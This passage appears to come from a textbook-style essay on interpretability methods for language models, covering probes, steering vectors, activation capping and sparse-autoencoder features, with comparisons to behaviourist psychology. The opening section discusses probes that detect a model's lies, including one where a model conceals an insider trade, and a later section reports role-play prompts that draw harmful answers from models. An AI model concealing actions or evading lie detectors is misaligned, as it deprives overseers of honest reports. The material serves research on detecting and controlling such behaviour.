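Meehl's seeds strengthened other responses and worked with other rats, so an experimenter had reason to call them a reinforcer before the next rat learned anything. A probe's success on new lies can help avoid circularity in the same way. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on one model's lies about geography, and the probe's score also rises when the model conceals an insider trade. The researcher can then use the direction the probe reads to explain the concealment, because the grounds for the direction's name came from other lies.

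This success is stronger evidence the more the new lies differ from those used in training. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small model's lies about geography and found that it perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies all followed the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template. Testing three subjects with the same template is closer to running one test than three, much as testing five rats in one maze gave weaker evidence than a new task.

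Success on other models is a different kind of evidence from success with other rats. An experimenter can give the same seeds to a second rat, but a researcher cannot simply apply a direction found in one model to another, because the second model's activations may differ in number and meaning. Cooney and colleagues tested their detectors on 31 models and trained new probes for each one. Good results across models show that the training method works widely, as a feeding schedule might work for many species, but they do not show that the models share a single state of deception.

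Meehl's Martian also put the seeds in the maze and took them away, so the link between reward and learning was never just a correlation. A probe can detect every new lie without anyone having changed the activations it reads, so its accuracy alone doesn't show that those activations affect behaviour.

An explanation can survive exceptions if researchers can predict them, as Premack did for rewards. Von Klinski and colleagues came close when they suspected that earlier probes confused truth with obedience, built a test in which the two conflicted, and trained a better probe by separating them. But their account is incomplete. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on that test and two others, yet its AUROC was only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character's prompt. Something else is probably correlated with truth in that probe's training data,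 and nobody has yet identified it.

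## Directions added to activations to change behaviour

Researchers can test whether a state that a probe reads affects what the model writes by changing the activations while the network runs. In *steering*, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations at one or more layers and observe whether and how the output changes.

### Building a direction from two averages

The usual method needs two sets of texts, one in which the model shows a trait, such as cheerfulness, and a similar set in which it does not. The researcher records the activations at one layer for both sets. If *m*₁ is the average for the cheerful texts and *m*₀ is the average for the others, the *difference-of-means* direction is

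*v* = *m*₁ − *m*₀

To steer the model, the researcher adds *αv* to its activations *a*. The number *α* sets the strength of the steering, and a negative *α* pushes the model away from the trait.

If a network had only two activations per token, and they averaged (3, 7) over cheerful texts and (2, 2) over neutral ones, the difference *v* would be (1, 5). Adding *v* at a strength of 2 would turn (2, 2) into (4, 12). *v* includes every average difference between the two sets of activations, so if the cheerful texts were also shorter, *v* would partly be a direction for short texts.

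Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built a direction for a whole character. Developers train chatbots to answer as a helpful AI assistant, and the researchers asked three such models to play 275 other characters, including a ghost, a bard and a consultant. They used five sets of instructions and 240 questions for each character, which gave 1,200 answers per character. Another model judged whether each answer was in character, and the researchers dropped those that were not. They averaged the activations for each character, averaged the results over all the characters, and subtracted this from the average for the model's ordinary answers to get the direction they called the "Assistant Axis".

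### Setting the variable by hand

A researcher who steers a model chooses the coefficient *α* before the model responds, so *α* does not depend on the response. An observer who infers thirst from drinking, by contrast, cannot tell that a rat is thirsty until it has drunk. Steering also leaves the prompt unchanged. In Skinner's chain from water deprivation through thirst to drinking, this would be like changing the thirst without changing the deprivation.

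Steering is like pushing a barometer's needle down to see whether it rains. If the text changes, the activations were more than an indicator.

Lu and colleagues steered three models while asking them to play 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as a lawyer or a debugger. Without steering, the models usually took on these roles while still calling themselves AI. For example, when the researchers told Qwen 3 32B that it was a debugger and asked for its name, it gave its own. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. All three models took on new identities more often when steered this way. Qwen tended to invent human lives, Gemma 2 27B tended to use nonhuman names, and Llama 3.3 70B did both about equally.

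User messages also move a model along this axis. In conversations with simulated users, the content of the latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the model's next answer. Technical questions and requests for checklists kept the model near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that it reflect on its own workings moved it away. The axis is therefore linked to earlier conditions as well as to later responses, as an intervening construct should be.

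### Cheerful text from cheerful text

Suppose a researcher builds a direction from cheerful text, adds it to a model's activations, and gets more cheerful text. The claim that the addition caused the change isn't circular, because the same model wrote less cheerfully from the same prompt without it. But saying that the text became more cheerful because the model's "cheerfulness" rose explains almost nothing. Similarly, testing opium against a placebo could show that it causes sleep, but attributing the effect to a "dormitive virtue" would still explain little about how opium works.

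The result is also hard to avoid. Add *v* at a strength of 1 to the average activations for neutral text:

*m*₀ + (*m*₁ − *m*₀) = *m*₁

Adding *v* gives the network the activations it has, on average, when the text is cheerful. The later layers work from those activations, so we should expect more cheerful text whatever *v* represents. This result isn't guaranteed, because no single text has exactly average activations, but getting it is weak evidence about what *v* represents.

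In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering a model along a direction from joy to anger changed the emotional tone of its text, and three blinded raters all agreed about the change. The paper concludes that such directions are "actively involved" in how the model generates emotion. The experiment shows that adding them changes the tone, but not whether the model relies on them when it writes an angry sentence without steering.

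Some checks are closer still to a circle. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked in all nine models tested, and gives as evidence how far the activation of the target emotion rose. But adding *αv* raises the score along *v* by arithmetic:

(*a* + *αv*) · *v* = *a* · *v* + *α*(*v* · *v*)

Here *a* · *v* is the score of *a* along *v*. For the direction (1, 5), *v* · *v* is 1 × 1 + 5 × 5 = 26, so steering at a strength of 2 raises the score by 52 before later layers process the changed activation. Those layers might change the score before the researcher reads it, so a rise measured after them doesn't follow from the arithmetic alone, but it is still a change in the score and not in behaviour. With similar strengths, the rises ranged from 16 in one model to 7,591 in another. Most of that range came from how unevenly each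 model's activations spread over their dimensions, and had little to do with emotion.

### Frightening photographs and damaged buildings

The name of a direction becomes more informative when it correctly predicts an effect on some other behaviour. In psychology, frightened people tend to make more cautious choices and judge risks to be higher, although one large recent experiment found no significant effect of passing emotions on people's willingness to take risks. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, drew on this psychology to ask whether adding a fear direction would make a model more likely to declare a damaged building unsafe.

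The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accepts pictures as well as text. Zhou built the direction from photographs of people in various scenes, with neutral scenes for comparison. A group of 655 people recruited online had labelled the photographs with the emotion of the whole scene. A direction that partly represented rubble would affect verdicts on buildings for reasons unrelated to emotion, so Zhou removed photographs of damage, disasters and construction sites, using keywords, a different image model and a search for near-duplicates. These checks removed 45% of the frightening photographs but only 7% of the happy ones.

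Zhou also had to avoid building the direction from the model's own answers, and so used the last token of the question. When the model named the emotion in a photograph, a probe applied to the first token of its answer was right 66% of the time at the start of the network, because that token already contained the answer. At the last token of the question, the same probe was right 25% of the time, which is chance for four emotions.

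After fixing the direction on the emotion photographs, Zhou applied it to 65 buildings photographed after earthquakes. The model described each building, rating the severity of six hazards, and then labelled it Green, Yellow or Red (unsafe).

| | Unsafe buildings labelled Red | Other buildings labelled Red | Sensitivity, *d*′ | Criterion, *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 of 37 | 0 of 28 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
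| Fear direction added | 28 of 37 | about 10 of 28 | 1.03 | −0.16 |

(The figure of about 10 follows from Zhou's values for *d*′ and *c*.) When Zhou subtracted the fear direction, the model labelled no building Red. A random direction of the same length and a happiness direction had no significant effect.

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates how well an observer can tell two kinds of case apart from how much evidence the observer needs before raising an alarm. Let *H* be the share of unsafe buildings labelled Red and *F* the share of the others labelled Red. The function *z* turns a share into a position on a bell curve, with *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) about 1. Then

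*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Because *z*(0) is infinite, Zhou added 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. Without steering, *H* is 10.5/38 = 0.276 and *F* is 0.5/29 = 0.017. Their *z* values are −0.59 and −2.11, so *d*′ is 1.52 and *c* is 1.35.

Adding the fear direction lowered the criterion steeply and sensitivity somewhat. The model became more likely to say Red but no better at telling which buildings should be rated Red. A count of correct answers would hide this, because the model's score on whether a building was unsafe rose from 38 out of 65 to about 46 even though its sensitivity fell.

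This is better evidence for the name "fear" than frightened-sounding prose would have been, because the direction came from one kind of picture and changed verdicts about another kind in the way one would expect from human fear. But a direction meaning "this scene is dangerous" would also produce more Red labels. Frightening scenes usually contain something dangerous, and Zhou removed pictures of damage and disaster but not of every threat. To separate fear from danger, a researcher could use pictures of people frightened in safe places, such as on a roller coaster.

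The experiment doesn't separate fear from other unpleasant emotions either. Zhou planned to compare it with sadness, but found no usable steering strength for the sadness direction. Zhou also found that the model needed a small group of neurons to recognise fear in photographs, but these neurons contributed nothing to the change in verdicts. The change therefore depended at least partly on something other than what the model used to recognise fear.

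### How different the second behaviour is

In Zhou's experiment, steering the model only while it described the buildings produced 94.4% of the effect. The fear direction may simply have made the descriptions more alarming, and the labels followed from them. If so, the second behaviour is more closely related to the first than a safety verdict and a frightening photograph seem to be.

A similar doubt applies to a result in *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), which built directions from instructions such as "Answer with joy". Steered models answered all of a set of factual questions correctly with the joy direction, but only 81% with sadness and 78% with disgust. One model steered towards sadness gave Alexander Graham Bell's surname as "Bonniweeper", which contains fragments of sad words. The lower accuracy may therefore mean that the familiar effect of steering on wording also alters factual answers,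 rather than that sadness impairs memory, as a psychologist might suppose.

Instructions and steering are two ways of producing a state, as dry food and salt were two of Miller's ways of making rats thirsty. A classifier recognised the intended emotion in 69.8% of the steered texts and 53.1% of the texts written under instruction. One could weaken the steering until its figure also fell to 53.1%, then compare the model's accuracy on the factual questions under each method. If both methods act through a single state of sadness, the accuracy should match too.

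Lu and colleagues also tested steering on a behaviour less like the one they had started with. They used 1,100 prompts that told a model to play a character likely to help with something harmful. Without steering, the three models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these prompts. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced that share. For example, when Llama played an eco-extremist and had to suggest ways of disrupting businesses, the steered version proposed boycotts instead of vandalism. Giving harmful advice is a different behaviour from inventing a name, but these prompts work by getting the model into character, so steering's effect on role-play could also explain the drop in harmful answers.

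Lu and colleagues also took the axis from the finished models and added it to the base versions, which developers have trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. When completing sentences such as "My job is to", the base models then described themselves more often as therapists or consultants, and less often as having a religious purpose. These models had no trained Assistant character to return to, so "Assistant" is too narrow a name for what the axis does in them. Lu and colleagues concluded that the Assistant largely grew out of helpful human characters in the original training text.

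The axis also leaves some behaviour unexplained. A model moves about as far from the Assistant when playing an angel as when playing a demon, but it gives harmful answers more often when playing a demon.

### Two directions with the same effect

Even when steering works and the behaviour is new, the experiment may not identify the direction that the network uses. In the network with two activations, suppose that the cheerfulness of the output depends only on the first activation. The second records the number of exclamation marks in the prompt, and nothing later in the network uses it. The difference of means was (1, 5) because cheerful prompts had more exclamation marks.

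| Added to (2, 2) | New activations | Cheerfulness of the output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (2, 2) | 2 |
| (1, 0) | (3, 2) | 3 |
| (1, 5) | (3, 7) | 3 |
| (0, 5) | (2, 7) | 2 |

Adding (1, 0) and adding (1, 5) change the output equally, because the output depends only on the first coordinate. A researcher who tried only (1, 5) might call it the cheerfulness direction, although it points 79 degrees away from (1, 0), the direction that the output depends on.

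Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalised this argument. For small changes, a network is roughly linear, so there is a matrix *J* that turns a change in activations into a change in output. Steering with *v* changes the output by *αJv*. If *v*₀ is any direction that *J* turns into zero, then

*J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv* + *Jv*₀ = *Jv*

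so *v* and *v* + *v*₀ have the same effect. If the output depends on only *k* combinations of *d* activations, there are *d* − *k* dimensions from which to choose *v*₀.

They then tested two real models on five traits, such as formality and politeness. They built each direction from 50 pairs of prompts, added a random direction at right angles to it, and compared the outputs with and without the random direction. Averaged over the traits, the difference was 0.119 standard deviations for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.131 for Qwen 2.5 3B. They had decided to treat anything below 0.2 as negligible. In a further test with 50 random directions per trait, the average difference exceeded 0.2 for sentiment in both models (0.265 and 0.291) and for politeness in Llama.

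These experiments support the algebra less firmly than Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest. A small difference between two steered outputs could mean that both directions work equally well, or that neither does much. In one comparison, two sentiment directions for Llama were partly opposed but still gave similar outputs. This would be surprising if both directions strongly affected sentiment, but not if their effects were weak.

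The algebra holds only for the outputs that the researcher measures. If the second activation also affects the length of the text, (1, 5) will change the length and (1, 0) will not, so the two directions are no longer equivalent. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Tests on different behaviours therefore help to determine which direction the network uses, as well as what to call it.

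### Random directions

Any large change to a network's activations may alter its output, so researchers often compare their direction with a random one of the same length. If adding the random direction makes the network describe buildings as equally unsafe, the effect does not depend on what the fear direction represents.

Random directions can also change behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), researchers tried to steer a model called OLMo towards or away from social events in its stories. At the two greatest strengths, a random direction reduced such events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. At the greatest strength, the chosen direction raised them by 33.9 points compared with the random direction, or lowered them by 24.9 when reversed. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), random directions made some larger Qwen models drift from Chinese into English, though less than directions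 built for that purpose did. A researcher who compared the steered models only with unsteered ones would have attributed some of this drift to the purpose-built directions.

One possible reason is that most language models rescale their activations before each layer processes them. Suppose the activations have a length of 10 and a researcher adds a random direction of length 10 at right angles to them. The new length is √200, or about 14.1. Rescaling the result to a length of 10 shrinks the original activations to 71% of their former size. The random direction therefore weakens all the information they contained, even if it carries none itself.

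Comparing the chosen direction with a single random direction is also a weak test. If the chosen direction were no better than a random one, it would still have the larger effect half the time. The chance that it would have a larger effect than all of *n* random directions is 1/(*n* + 1), so a researcher needs 19 random directions to bring this down to 1 in 20.

Beating all 19 random directions would still leave many rival explanations. In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular one, including those for danger, sadness and exclamation marks. Random directions therefore test whether any push of that size would have the same effect, but not whether a push towards something related to fear would. Zhou's happiness direction was a stricter control because it came from the same kind of photographs by the same method. A working sadness direction would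 have been stricter still.

### Activations outside their normal range

Strong steering can give a network activations that no prompt would produce. Its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works, just as an animal's reaction to a huge dose of a hormone may reveal little about what the hormone does in ordinary amounts. In the experiment on joy and anger, text steered towards joy stayed fluent, but text steered towards anger turned into garbled profanity. When Lu and colleagues steered far from the Assistant, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, theatrical prose, and Qwen's debugger said it was called C-17 and prayed to "the god of the code". These results are not enough to conclude that the opposite of the Assistant in these models is a mystic.

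The problem also makes curved relationships between an emotion and performance harder to interpret. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered models with emotions while testing their reasoning, safety and performance on multi-step tasks. Some emotions improved performance, but the effects did not simply grow with the amount of emotion, a pattern the researchers considered consistent with psychological theories. If performance rises and then falls as more of an emotion is added, the model might be doing worse for the same reason an over-excited person does, or the steering might have pushed its activations outside their normal range. Adding a random direction at the same strengths would help distinguish these explanations.

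Lu and colleagues avoided large pushes by intervening only when the activations strayed. Let *v* be the Assistant Axis, scaled to a length of 1, and let *τ* be the lowest score they allow. Their rule, which they call activation capping, replaces the activations *h* with

*h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0)

If *τ* is 5 and the activations score 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If they score 2, the minimum is −3, so the rule adds 3*v* and raises the score to 5. Lu and colleagues set *τ* near the average score of ordinary Assistant answers. With the best settings, harmful answers to the role-playing prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of other abilities. Lu and colleagues chose these settings using the same prompts and tests, so the results may look slightly better than they should.

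Capping gives better evidence about the axis than extreme steering because it returns the score to a level typical of the model's ordinary answers. But the rest of the activations still come from a harmful prompt, so the network may never produce this combination by itself.

### Parts that compensate

Steering adds a direction to a network's activations. Researchers also remove parts of a network, but other parts may then compensate. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that disabling some of the components that move information between tokens leads later components to partly take over, to a degree that varies by input.

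Suppose one component adds 6 to a model's score for a cheerful word. A second component normally adds nothing, but adds 4 when the first is missing. Removing the first therefore lowers the score by 2, and removing the second has no effect. A researcher who removed each one separately would conclude that the first matters little and the second not at all, but removing both lowers the score by 6.

Neuroscientists found a backup of this kind in mice preparing to move. Cells in a region on both sides of the brain stay active before the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to its normal pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the animal had to move. Hu and colleagues explain that either side can maintain the preparation and restore the other, which an experiment on one side alone could not have shown.

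The effect of adding a direction also depends on later layers, which might counteract part of a fear direction or amplify it. A small change in behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a direction is unimportant, and a large change may be due largely to the later layers. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state what operation a component performs and predict where in the network and when its effects should appear, and what should stay the same.

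### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks using a ranking by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence for a claim at one level does not establish a claim at a higher level. For a direction built from cheerful text, the levels are:

| Level | Question | What the evidence supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations go with cheerful text? | A probe can read cheerfulness from this layer | Whether the network uses what the probe reads |
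| Intervention | Does changing the activations change the text? | Adding this direction makes text more cheerful, on average, in the conditions tested | Whether this is the network's usual or only route to cheerful text |
| Counterfactual | Would this particular reply have been less cheerful if the activations had been different? | The change would have altered this reply | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

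Steering is evidence at the second level. It shows that a direction is sufficient to change behaviour under the conditions tested, but not that it is necessary, since the model may have other ways of producing the same text. Joshi and colleagues conclude that steering finds a "control handle". To claim that the model represents cheerfulness along that direction, a researcher would need further evidence, such as similar effects on new kinds of text, little effect on unrelated behaviour, and predictable results when several directions are added together.

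Researchers often describe their results in stronger terms than this. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as going beyond the evidence. Usually the problem was a verb such as "encodes", which suggests that the network uses the information, when the experiment had shown only that researchers could read or change it. Joshi and colleagues classified the claims by their wording, so some of the claims that seem too strong may reflect habits of phrasing rather than errors of reasoning.

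Running a network twice on the same prompt can test some counterfactual claims about it. Zhou's model always gives the same output for the same input, so Zhou could take a building that the model had labelled Yellow, add the fear direction, and see whether the label became Red. If it did, that would show that this addition changes this label, but not that the model originally chose Yellow because it had too little fear. To show that, Zhou would have to know what the activations would have been if the model had been more afraid and nothing else had differed. Adding (1, 0) and adding (1, 5) give two different answers to that question, and both would turn the label Red.

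## Learned features and the names given to them

Researchers derived the deception probes and the fear direction from labelled answers and photographs. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns directions from activations without such labels, so these directions do not depend on the behaviour that somebody later wants to explain.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes this kind of research as a cycle in which researchers break a network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal against the network's behaviour. Sparse autoencoders do the first step. Circularity can return in the second step, when people name the parts and use those names in explanations.

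### Rewriting activations with a dictionary

Each neuron supplies one number in the list of activations, but many neurons respond to several unrelated properties of the text. One proposed reason is *superposition*, in which a network represents more properties than it has activations. Shi and colleagues show how two properties can share a single number. Suppose that French text raises the number by 1 and text about dogs lowers it by 1. If each property occurs independently in 5% of texts, they occur together in only 0.25%. The number is wrong only in those texts, where it is 0, as if neither property were present.

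A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this sharing. It has a dictionary of directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, usually many more than there are activations. For each list of activations *a*, it computes an amount *z* for every direction. No amount is negative and most are zero. The reconstruction is

*â* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *c*

where *c* is the same for every text. Training adjusts the dictionary, and the rule for computing the amounts, to reduce

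|*a* − *â*|² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total of the amounts, weighted by *λ*. Other versions limit how many amounts can be above zero. Researchers call each direction, together with its amount, a *feature*, and the feature is active when its amount is above zero.

Suppose the activations for some text are (3, 4) and every direction must have a length of 1. A dictionary containing (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs them exactly with amounts of 3 and 4, which total 7. A dictionary containing (0.6, 0.8) also reconstructs them exactly, with a single amount of 5, so its penalty is lower. Neither term of the formula depends on what later layers do with the activations, so the lower penalty is no evidence that the network treats (3, 4) as one thing rather than two.

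Reconstruction error is also a poor measure of what matters for behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment that split the activations for a concept into two parts, one of which accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance. Replacing that part with the corresponding part of a second concept put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the much larger remainder was replaced instead.

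Anyone can compute a feature's activation before the network answers, and its definition uses no record of the network's behaviour, so it does not begin as a response-inferred construct. But it also begins without any meaning. "The model lied because feature 4,051 was active" could be true, and a researcher could test it by removing the feature, but a reader would learn almost nothing about the lie from it.

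### Naming features and choosing which to cite

To name a feature, researchers usually collect the texts in which it is most active and look for something those texts have in common. Dictionaries can contain millions of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses language models to write the names and separate tests to score them. A common test is whether the name predicts which new texts will activate the feature. Joshi and colleagues point out that a name that passes this test describes when the feature is active, but not what effect its activity has.

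Suppose a researcher names a feature "deception" because the texts that most activate it are lies the model wrote. Using that name to explain one of those lies would be circular. The researcher could avoid this by basing the name on other texts, such as newspaper reports of fraud. But then the feature might be active whenever fraud is the topic, including when the model describes a fraud honestly.

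People also find patterns where there may be no feature to name. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, who showed annotators sets of sentences, each set containing those that produced the highest values of a single activation in BERT. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of these sets, in 82% of the sets for random directions, and in 14% of sets of random sentences. Sentences that lie far along any direction tend to resemble one another, so a convincing name is weak evidence that the network uses the direction. One activation received three incompatible descriptions, each from a different collection of texts.

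Behaviour can also return when a researcher has seen an output and then looks for features to explain it. Imagine that 100 features are active at each token of a 50-token reply, and that one feature in 1,000 has a name that suggests deception. If the active features had nothing to do with the reply, the researcher would still expect to find

100 × 50 × 0.001 = 5

active "deception" features. The chance of finding none would be 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. (In practice the same features recur from token to token, which makes finding none more likely.) Someone who has just read a lie can therefore nearly always find a feature that seems to explain it, even if every name is accurate. To prevent this, the researcher can choose the features before seeing the reply and check how often they are active in honest replies.

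### A classifier that learned gender instead of profession

Samuel Marks and colleagues carried a set of features all the way from discovery to a prediction about new cases, using a method called SHIFT. Shi and colleagues report the results. The task was to classify people by profession from text about them, using a simple classifier applied to a language model's activations. In the training data, gender predicted profession perfectly, as if every nurse were a woman and every professor a man. The classifier could therefore succeed by detecting gender. The researchers did this with two models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B:

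1. **Discovery.** They used dictionaries of features learned from the models' activations. This step would have failed if no features had separated gender from profession.
2. **Selection.** They estimated which features influenced the classifier's output, and found 67 in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. Because they used the output to choose the features, this step alone could not justify any name.
3. **Naming.** A person examined each feature and judged whether it was relevant to profession. The answer was no for 55 features in Pythia and 43 in Gemma. Some of these judgements could have been wrong, and nothing up to this point would have revealed it.
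4. **Intervention.** They set those features to zero. This could have had no effect, or damaged the classifier.
5. **Prediction.** They tested the classifier on a balanced set, in which both professions included men and women. If the judgements were right, it should have done better on people who broke the old pattern, such as male nurses.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for whichever combination of gender and profession the classifier handled worst:

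| | Pythia 70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Randomly chosen features removed | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Features judged irrelevant removed | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| The same features removed and the classifier retrained | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 91.9 | 93.1 |

The prediction clearly succeeded in Pythia. Removing the same number of randomly chosen features had no effect, so the improvement depended on which features the person had chosen. In Gemma, the result before retraining is less impressive than it looks, because random guessing would also get about 50% right in every group. After retraining, both classifiers came close to the ones trained on balanced data.

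An explanation such as "the classifier called this man a professor because it was using gender" is not circular here, because the judgements about the features came from examining them individually and predicted results for people in another dataset. The balanced set separated two things that had always occurred together, as the crossed experiment on taboo words did.

But the experiment tested 55 judgements at once. Several features could have been misnamed without spoiling the result, so it gives only modest support to any single name. The person also knew in advance that gender was the likely problem. A rival method that used 20 hand-chosen keywords instead of learned features scored 67.7% on Pythia and 86.7% on Gemma. It did worse than removing features in one model and much better in the other, so the experiment does not show that learned features are the best way to divide up the activations.

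### Whether features are real units

A name such as "gender" would mean more if the feature were a unit the network uses and not just one of many convenient ways to describe its activations. There is some reason to doubt that it is, because a larger dictionary can score better on the training formula even when the data are simple. In one study that Shi and colleagues describe, the data came from two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions. Over most of the range of penalty weights tested, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 directions had a lower combined error and penalty than the best possible dictionary of two. Finding more and finer features with a larger dictionary therefore does not show that the network contains them.

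The penalty can also make a feature inactive when the property it is named after is present. For example, a model might have one direction for "begins with S" and another, at right angles to it, for the word "short". If the dictionary contains both, reconstructing "short" requires an activation of 1 on each, and the penalty applies to the total of 2. If the dictionary replaces the second direction with one halfway between them, an activation of about 1.4 on that direction alone gives the same reconstruction with a smaller penalty. The S feature is then active for "sun" and "sand" but not for "short".

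Researchers found such a case in Gemma 2 2B. A feature that mostly matched a probe for words beginning with S was inactive on "short", and a feature for that word was active instead. When they removed the "short" feature, the model's score for the correct first letter fell by more than 6 relative to the average wrong letter, which divides its odds by about 400. No other feature had an effect above 0.5. The drop disappeared when they first removed the S direction from the "short" feature. Someone who relied on the S feature's name would have wrongly concluded that the model had no information about the first letter of "short".

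Different dictionaries also divide the same activations differently. One group trained a second sparse autoencoder to rebuild the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary from 2,304 new ones. Using about four of these for each original direction accounted for 55% of the variance in the originals. Many features that looked basic could therefore be partly built from others, though the study did not test whether the network combines them in this way.

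Researchers can also work without a learned dictionary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected single neurons by what activated them and what they contributed to the output. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. If neurons and learned features can both be useful for the same tasks, usefulness cannot show which are the network's real units.

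Another test is to train the same kind of autoencoder twice, from different random starting values. In one comparison of two dictionaries with 3,072 features each, 94% of the features in the first had a partner in the second whose direction was within about 46 degrees. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so the agreement is real but loose. Results also depend on how the autoencoder is trained. In another study, dictionaries trained only to preserve the network's output learned different features each time. One method's reported stability came from giving every run the same starting values.

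Features that do not recur from one run to the next may still lie in a subspace that does. Suppose part of the activations varies within a plane. One run might describe the plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The runs share no direction, yet either pair can describe every point in the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in real dictionaries. Features that recurred carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next word, while the unstable ones had weak effects but lay in subspaces that recurred. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that an explanation may hold for a subspace even when it fails for single features. If so, choosing between the two pairs resembles choosing how to group the factors in Hull's equation.

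Autoencoders with some random directions can score about as well as fully trained ones on some standard tests. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a real network's activations but kept some of their directions at or near random starting values. On a test of automatically written names, these scored 0.87 and fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of editing the network's answers, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72 respectively. In a different test, which required controlling a particular computation with a few features, dictionaries with random directions did much worse than trained ones. Training the directions therefore has some benefit, but a good score for the names is not evidence of that benefit.

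Researchers have also trained autoencoders on networks with random weights. In chess models, where features can be checked against the position on the board, features from trained networks did much better than those from random ones. But on one language-model benchmark, the random network scored higher than the trained one. That benchmark scores each network relative to probes trained on its own activations, and the random network's probes were worse, so a high score was easier to reach. Joshi and colleagues also note that automatically written names can score well on random structure.

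### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims that a researcher might make about a feature. The examples apply them to gender in the activations of the model that SHIFT edited:

| Level | Claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some method can read the property better than a guess that ignores the activations | The activations carry some information about gender |
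| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of method can read it to a stated accuracy | A linear probe reads gender with less than 5% of the variance unexplained |
| 3. Identification | The researcher has recovered the underlying directions themselves | This is the network's own gender direction |
| 4. Functional substitution | Replacing the activations with their reconstruction preserves behaviour | The classifier gives the same answers from the reconstruction |
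| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route | Removing the gender feature changes the classifier's answers because it removes gender |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the effects of changes that were not used to construct it | The account correctly predicts what a new change will do to later layers and to the answers |

The levels are kinds of evidence, and satisfying one does not always mean satisfying the others. For example, a probe may predict gender accurately even though many other directions would work equally well, which satisfies level 2 but not level 3.

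Level 4 is easy to overrate when the subject is a *circuit*, a set of features whose connections are supposed to produce some behaviour. To find circuits in a large model, researchers can replace part of its computation with features and add "error nodes" for whatever the features leave out. The error nodes guarantee that the replacement gives the same output as the original model on the prompt being studied, so the match is not evidence for the circuit. In one model with 18 layers, 39% of the influence, weighted by path strength, passed through error nodes. Anthropic researchers who used the method judged that it gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

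Level 5 requires an experiment, but an explanation at this level can still be circular if the feature was selected for its effect. A researcher might test 1,000 features, find one that makes a model refuse requests, and name it "refusal" because of that effect. The researcher has discovered that the feature causes refusals, but explaining those same refusals by a "refusal feature" adds nothing to that discovery.

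The circularity objection is that an explanation predicts nothing beyond the observations it was inferred from. Level 6 meets this objection most directly because a claim at this level has to predict other observations. Held-out tests of a probe also use new cases, but they test only whether the probe can read a label. At level 6, the prediction has to follow from the researcher's account of the feature's role, so a wrong name or a wrong route can show up as a wrong prediction. SHIFT provides one such prediction about behaviour, for a group of features.

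In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Shi and colleagues report a preliminary attempt to make such predictions for single features. Features with similar activating texts can have different effects, so they made ten groups of three to five similar features and asked a language model which one in each group would steer the output on a given prompt. They scored the answers on a scale where 0 means the correct feature always came first and 0.5 is what random ranking would give. The score was 0.457 when the language model saw only the activating texts. It improved to 0.381 when the model also saw which later features each one influences, and to 0.355 when it saw, in addition, the words each feature directly makes more likely.

 

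Adding only the words to the activating texts gave 0.446, so most of the improvement came from the later features. The researchers had deliberately grouped features with similar activating texts, which made those texts less helpful than usual. Even so, a name based on them predicted poorly what a feature would do.

### Translating activations into text

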